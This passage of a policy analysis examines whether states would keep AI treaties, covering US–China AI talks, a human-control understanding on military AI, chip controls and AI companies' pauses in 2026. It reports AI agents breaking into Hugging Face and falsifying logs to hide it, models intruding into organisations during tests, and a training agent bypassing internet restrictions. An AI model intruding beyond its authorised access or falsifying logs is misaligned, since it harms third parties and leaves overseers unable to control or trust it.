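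The convention's third article excludes national defence and lets a member exempt work that protects its national security interests, as long as that work respects international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A military project to build a superintelligence would therefore fall outside the convention, and a company's unreleased model might as well. Governments could fully comply with this treaty while still racing each other, so we could not infer from a good record of compliance whether they would keep a treaty that stopped the race.

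The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued in September 2026, addressed the systems that the convention mostly does not cover. The United States and China did not sign the call. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023. That declaration warned that AI could do catastrophic harm but set no limits on it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their own accounts of the meeting. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Outsiders could hardly tell if either side broke it, because the evidence would be in the software and procedures of that side's most secret forces.

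Governments probably give up very little by promising not to let a computer launch their missiles. A government that did so would lose control of the decision its survival depends on, and it has reason to avoid that whatever its rival does. Downs and colleagues would expect such a promise to last without enforcement, because it requires almost no change in behaviour.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

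The two governments had also held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which did not become a regular series. They started again in September 2026, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. It said the next exchange would take place by November and the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems smarter than humans at everything. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave the same account but called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

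Neither the US nor China agreed to limit anything. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious and said AI should always remain under human control.

The two countries run the dialogue through their trade talks, which are led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two men had already held a first session. This could make it easier to link AI promises to trade benefits, which was Downs's remedy for treaties that are hard to enforce. It also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt the dialogue.

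The incident channel has a clearer purpose. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If agents like these had shut down a Chinese hospital instead, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether the US government had ordered an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if it protected sensitive information.

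A government that reports an incident admits that one of its laboratories lost control of a system, and it may reveal what the system can do. It faces no penalty for staying silent. But it would often want to report an accident that its rival was likely to trace back to it, since the rival might otherwise retaliate, and to that extent the channel is self-enforcing. It would have no such reason to report a secret project that its rival hasn't noticed, so the channel would do little to shorten the detection lag.

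### The November exchange

The Korea Times thought the exchange due by November was probably the next meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, it took place on 19 November, when the two met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command. He added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

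The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the two sides had also set a separate session between officials for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, suggested that the dialogue next take up the steps developers must complete before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met on the 27th or agreed on anything.

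Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

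The Chinese account is less detailed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. The Xinhua account doesn't mention military operations or any agreement about them. The United States had not yet published its account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared the day after the meeting. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

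If the two leaders did agree to this, they left the key words, "involved" and "major", undefined. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute counts as involved, and each government can decide for itself which operations are major. Vague wording gave Japan similar room to argue under the Washington Naval Treaty. A violation of this agreement would also be nearly invisible, because a drone that waits for a human command looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

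Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a marked change, since he had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. He didn't say what the guardrails would be, how the two governments would apply them or when they would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

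On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none.

If these controls keep the best American chips from China however it behaves, the United States can't also withhold them as a penalty for breaking an AI treaty unless it first offers to sell them. China may not value that offer highly, since Bessent said it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it may buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own.

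### Companies that promised to pause

AI companies resemble states in that each fears its rivals will overtake it and none can fully see into the others' laboratories. But a government can compel a company to keep its commitments, and a company can't respond to a breach with an air strike, so companies' conduct is only a rough guide to how states would behave.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

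Anthropic, a company known for its concern about safety, gave up its best-known promise partly for fear of losing a race. Critics of AI treaties can fairly cite this case, but Anthropic's rivals had not promised to stop if Anthropic stopped. In the repeated game, there is no reason to expect a player to hold back when its rival is racing anyway. A treaty would bind the rivals too, so the episode is better evidence about unilateral promises than about mutual ones. Anthropic also changed its policy publicly rather than breaking it in secret, much as Japan gave notice before it left the naval treaties.

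Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some work to their own disadvantage. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended, for two weeks, part of the training that was preparing its newest models for release. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

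On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

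These pauses suggest that companies sometimes hold back even when their competitors don't. No treaty required them, and OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals went on selling their products. But the companies were also protecting themselves, since a company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it resumed its largest run. A company can stop for a few weeks without falling behind its rivals, but an AI treaty might require states to stop for years.

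Anthropic paused some of its work within months of dropping its promise to pause, which suggests that the danger the company could see influenced it more than the promise had. This fits Katzke and Futerman's argument that competitors have their own reasons to avoid a reckless race. It also suggests that restraint may come only after something has gone wrong, which is dangerous if the first serious failure might be irreversible.

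Outsiders learned of the pauses mostly from the companies. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If both follow through, each company will have independent evidence about the other for the first time, though either could later end the evaluators' access.

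The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on outsiders. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The following week he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord is too recent to have a record of compliance. As AP describes it, it covers how the companies supervise themselves but does not limit how powerful a system they may build.

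### Fear of cheating, or no wish for limits

No treaty limits frontier AI, so those who say that states would break one whatever its terms have no violations to cite. They can point out that the two leading powers have promised each other little, and argue that governments don't bother to negotiate limits they expect their rivals to ignore.

The two governments might have made the same weak promises if neither wanted limits at all. Earlier negotiations suggest how to tell whether governments fear cheating or simply don't want limits. When governments wanted a limit but feared cheating, as the Americans did in 1946 and again over intermediate-range missiles, they proposed the limit and then argued about inspectors and penalties. The published accounts of the 2026 summits describe no such argument. Trump said he avoided guardrails in September to preserve American leadership, which is how a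 government that expects to win the race would reason. China, for its part, is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA. He suspects that the September summit achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries now allow.

Lack of interest therefore explains the record somewhat better than fear of cheating, but the two are hard to separate completely. A president may value a lead partly because he wouldn't trust his rival to honour a limit, and may never say so in public. The selection problem also applies to anything the two governments sign, since they are likely to start with promises they already meant to keep.

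A government's interest in limiting AI can change faster than its trust in the other side, however. In September Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, but by November he was announcing joint guardrails. If those guardrails required something burdensome that the other side could check, such as pre-release tests with foreign observers present, they would give the first real evidence of how the two governments treat a limit on AI. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.
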